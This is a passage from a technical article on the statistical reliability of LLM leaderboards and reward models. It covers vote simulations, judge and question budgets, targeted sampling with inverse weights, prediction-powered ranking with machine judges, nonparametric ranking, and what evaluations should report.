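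All votes on one question should go on the same side of the split, and ideally so should all votes by one person. Otherwise the held-out votes share questions or voters with the votes used to fit the model. Outsiders can't group votes by person in the Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used, because the data don't identify voters. If several prior settings predict the held-out votes about equally well, the analyst should report the leader under each.

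### Simulating votes from known scores

A simulation measures how often a method finds the right leader when the right answer is known:

1. Take a set of scores, such as the fitted ones, as the truth.
2. Draw a random result for every vote actually cast, keeping the real number of votes for each pair.
3. Refit with the same prior, tie rule and software settings.
4. Repeat a thousand times and count how often the true leader comes first.

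If the 7-point gap at the top of Arena's late November table were the true gap, the leader would beat the runner-up in about 89% of such runs. But a model in first place has probably had some luck, so the true gap is likely smaller. If it were half as large, the leader would win 73% of the runs. The analyst should therefore repeat the simulation with smaller gaps.

Liu and colleagues simulated eight models and five biased judges, with 10,000 verdicts in each run. Their full method identified the best model in 96 runs out of 100, while a version that corrected only for answer length did so in 12. The typical error in the predicted chances of winning was 2.4 percentage points for the full method and 5.3 for the length-only version, so the length-only version ranked the wrong model first in most runs despite a fairly small loss of accuracy.

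Simulated votes are usually more regular than real ones, and if they are generated from the Bradley–Terry formula, the test can't show what happens when that formula is wrong. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, avoided this by using a reward model to choose the winners among ten models' stored answers to real questions. With 10,000 votes, most of them on the models that seemed strongest, a fit to the votes alone ranked all ten models correctly in 29% of trials. Votes on the same question can also share errors. When Liu and colleagues simulated this but calculated intervals as if all votes were independent, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time.

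### Retraining reward models

For a reward model, the equivalent of a prior sweep is to retrain on the same labels and change one choice at a time: first the random seed, then the base model, then the penalty or the number of training passes. Changing the seed first shows how much the results vary by chance. If two models that differ only in seed choose different best answers on 20% of new prompts, and two that differ only in base model do so on 45%, the base model affects the results by more than chance would explain.

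Two reward models that each get 75% of held-out comparisons right can disagree on as many as half of them, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. So, as well as accuracy, the developer should compare which of, say, 16 answers each model scores highest, and how long, cautious or flattering those answers are. The last step is to train the same small language model against each reward model and compare what it writes. These runs should stop at the same KL distance from the reference model. Otherwise, if one reward model's rewards are twice as large, they will count twice as much relative to the KL penalty at the same β, and the comparison will mix differences in scale with differences in which answers the models reward.

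Testing every combination of three seeds, two base models and two penalties takes 12 training runs, so a developer may have to use small models. The prompts also need to cover subjects where the base models differ, because few ordinary coding questions would reveal a preference for "Love" over "Freedom". As with ensembles, agreement between runs doesn't prove that their results are right.

### More questions or more judges

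When these tests don't settle the order of the models, more evidence is needed. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026 the top model in Arena's mathematics ranking had a rank spread of 1 to 29.

New votes can go to new questions or to second opinions on old ones. If N questions get K votes each, the variance of A's win rate against B is

(σq² + σv²/K) / N

where σq² measures how much A's chance of winning differs between questions, and σv² is the remaining variance of a single vote. With the total N · K fixed, raising K makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged, so one vote per question is best. Suppose A's chance averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. A thousand votes on a thousand questions give a margin of about ±22 Elo points, and ten votes each on a hundred questions give ±34. Second opinions pay off when questions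 are expensive. If preparing a new question costs as much as five votes, the best K in this example is about five.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that, in experiments on rankings, rating each of n documents once consistently gave more stable results than rating each of n/2 documents twice.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion for a different task. They used ratings such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and asked how many it takes to show that one model matches people's ratings better than a slightly worse one. They simulated budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings from distributions fitted to real data. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance and, at that budget, the number of judges per item with the best result:

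| Data | Matching the majority: ratings (judges per item) | Matching the full spread of opinion: ratings (judges per item) | Judges per item for the narrowest interval, full spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (online comments) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 5 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 7 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 (tweets) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 8 |
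| Jobs, question 3 (tweets) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 1 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the advice as using more items to measure the majority view and more judges per item, often more than ten, to measure the range of opinion. The advice to use more judges needs some caution, because 1,000 ratings with 120 judges per item cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 judges per item cover only one tweet, which is too few for a real test. In the last column, the same budgets gave the narrowest intervals with eight judges or fewer per item. The researchers did not check their results by collecting new ratings.

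The budgets may also be too low, because the simulation treated every rating as independent, although most judges rate many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept each judge's ratings together when resampling. With this change, the budget needed to compare models on the majority label in the toxicity data rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

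Neither study used votes between two answers. For a leaderboard, adding new questions is the better default. Reward models are different because they are trained to predict how opinion splits on a single pair of answers.

### Aiming votes at close pairs

A site can also choose which models to show. In simulations by Sargent and colleagues, a rule that sampled all pairs equally identified the best model with statistical confidence in 38% of trials. A second rule, which gave 90% of votes to pairs that included a model that might still be the best, did so in 52%. The gain applied only to finding the best model, since the second rule leaves fewer votes for lower-ranked models.

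Targeted votes can ruin the intervals, because an ordinary fit gives more influence to the pairs that the site draws more often. The researchers checked nominal 90% intervals for the gaps between all ten models, and the table shows the coverage for the worst pair:

| Sampling rule | Ordinary fit | Fit with inverse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the five leading models | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly models with close scores | 50% | 87% |
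| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |

Inverse weights, which Arena also uses, fix the problem if the site has recorded the chance of drawing each pair at the time of each vote. A drawback is that, under the first rule, a vote on a rarely drawn pair counts about 41 times as much as one between two leading models. A site should therefore keep drawing every pair at some minimum rate.

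### Adding machine judgments

Prediction-powered ranking combines a few human votes with many verdicts from a language model, and uses the human votes to correct the machine's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate of A's win rate is

people's rate + λ · (judge's rate on all comparisons − judge's rate on those that people also judged)

Suppose people prefer A in 58% of 500 comparisons. The judge prefers A in 68% of the same 500, and in 70% of 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 58 + (70 − 68) = 60%. The subtraction cancels the judge's ten-point bias towards A and leaves a two-point correction, because the 500 questions appear slightly unfavourable to A. If the judge and people agree on 80% of comparisons, the best λ is about 0.59, which reduces the margin of error from ±4.3 percentage points to ±3.5, about as much as 250 more human votes would.

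Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, tested this on 12 models with 990 human votes. They compared each model's most likely rank with the one it got from a much larger set of human votes. The ranks differed for seven models, including the top two, when they used GPT-4's verdicts alone, and for three when they combined those verdicts with the 990 votes. GPT-4's verdicts alone gave narrower ranges of ranks, even though they were wrong more often.

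Their method assumes nobody chose the comparisons based on earlier votes. Sargent and colleagues removed that assumption by adding inverse weights. With the same targeted votes as before, machine verdicts raised the rate of identifying the best model from 52% to 74%.

### Relying less on Bradley–Terry

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid assuming that a single score explains every result. Their method, DMLRank, first trains any machine-learning model to predict the outcome for each pair of models on each question, optionally with a machine judge's verdict as an input. It then converts the predictions into scores of the analyst's choice, such as average win rates or the closest Bradley–Terry scores. Finally, it corrects the scores with the observed errors:

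correction for one vote = (effect of this pair on the score) · (actual result − predicted result) / (chance that the pair got a vote)

On artificial data with known answers, 95% intervals from the uncorrected predictions contained the truth in at most 20% of runs, compared with 85% to 97% for corrected intervals. The general version was less accurate than one based on the Bradley–Terry model when that model was exactly right, but did better when it was wrong. On 32,980 Arena questions and 20 models, the rankings broadly matched the published ranking, but some models changed places depending on the type of score.

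Fang and colleagues point out that counting methods like average win rates don't use indirect comparisons, such as comparing A with B through their results against C. This is a drawback when data is sparse. DMLRank can fill the gaps with its predictions, but the score for a pair with hardly any votes then comes mostly from the prediction model and its default settings.

These methods replace the prior with assumptions about how the votes came in:

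| Method | What it assumes in place of a prior |
|---|---|
| Chatzi and colleagues | Comparisons are independent draws from a fixed mix of questions, and people vote honestly |
| Sargent and colleagues | The site knows its chance of drawing each pair, that chance never gets close to zero, and no model is certain to beat another |
| Frauen and colleagues | Every pair can get a vote on every kind of question, and whether it does is unrelated to who would win |

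All three guarantees are for large samples, so none applies to the newcomer with three wins. Sargent and colleagues' simulations began by collecting votes until chains of wins connected all the models. Frauen and colleagues suggest capping very large inverse weights, but the cap is a new default that an analyst would also have to vary.

### What to report

A reader can repeat these tests if a leaderboard publishes:

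- the votes for each pair, including ties and "both are bad", with an anonymous code for each voter and question
- the chance of drawing the pair at each vote
- the tie rule, the weights, the software version and its stopping tolerance
- the prior's shape, its centre and its width in Elo points, or a statement that there is none
- the covariances between scores as well as the margins
- the prior width at which first place changes, the held-out log loss of every setting tried, and how often simulations recover the leader

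A reward model report should give:

- every individual label, with the number of judges per comparison
- the base model, the reference model and β
- the number of passes, the learning rate, the penalties and the seeds
- accuracy and examples of chosen answers for every training run, including the ones the developer did not release
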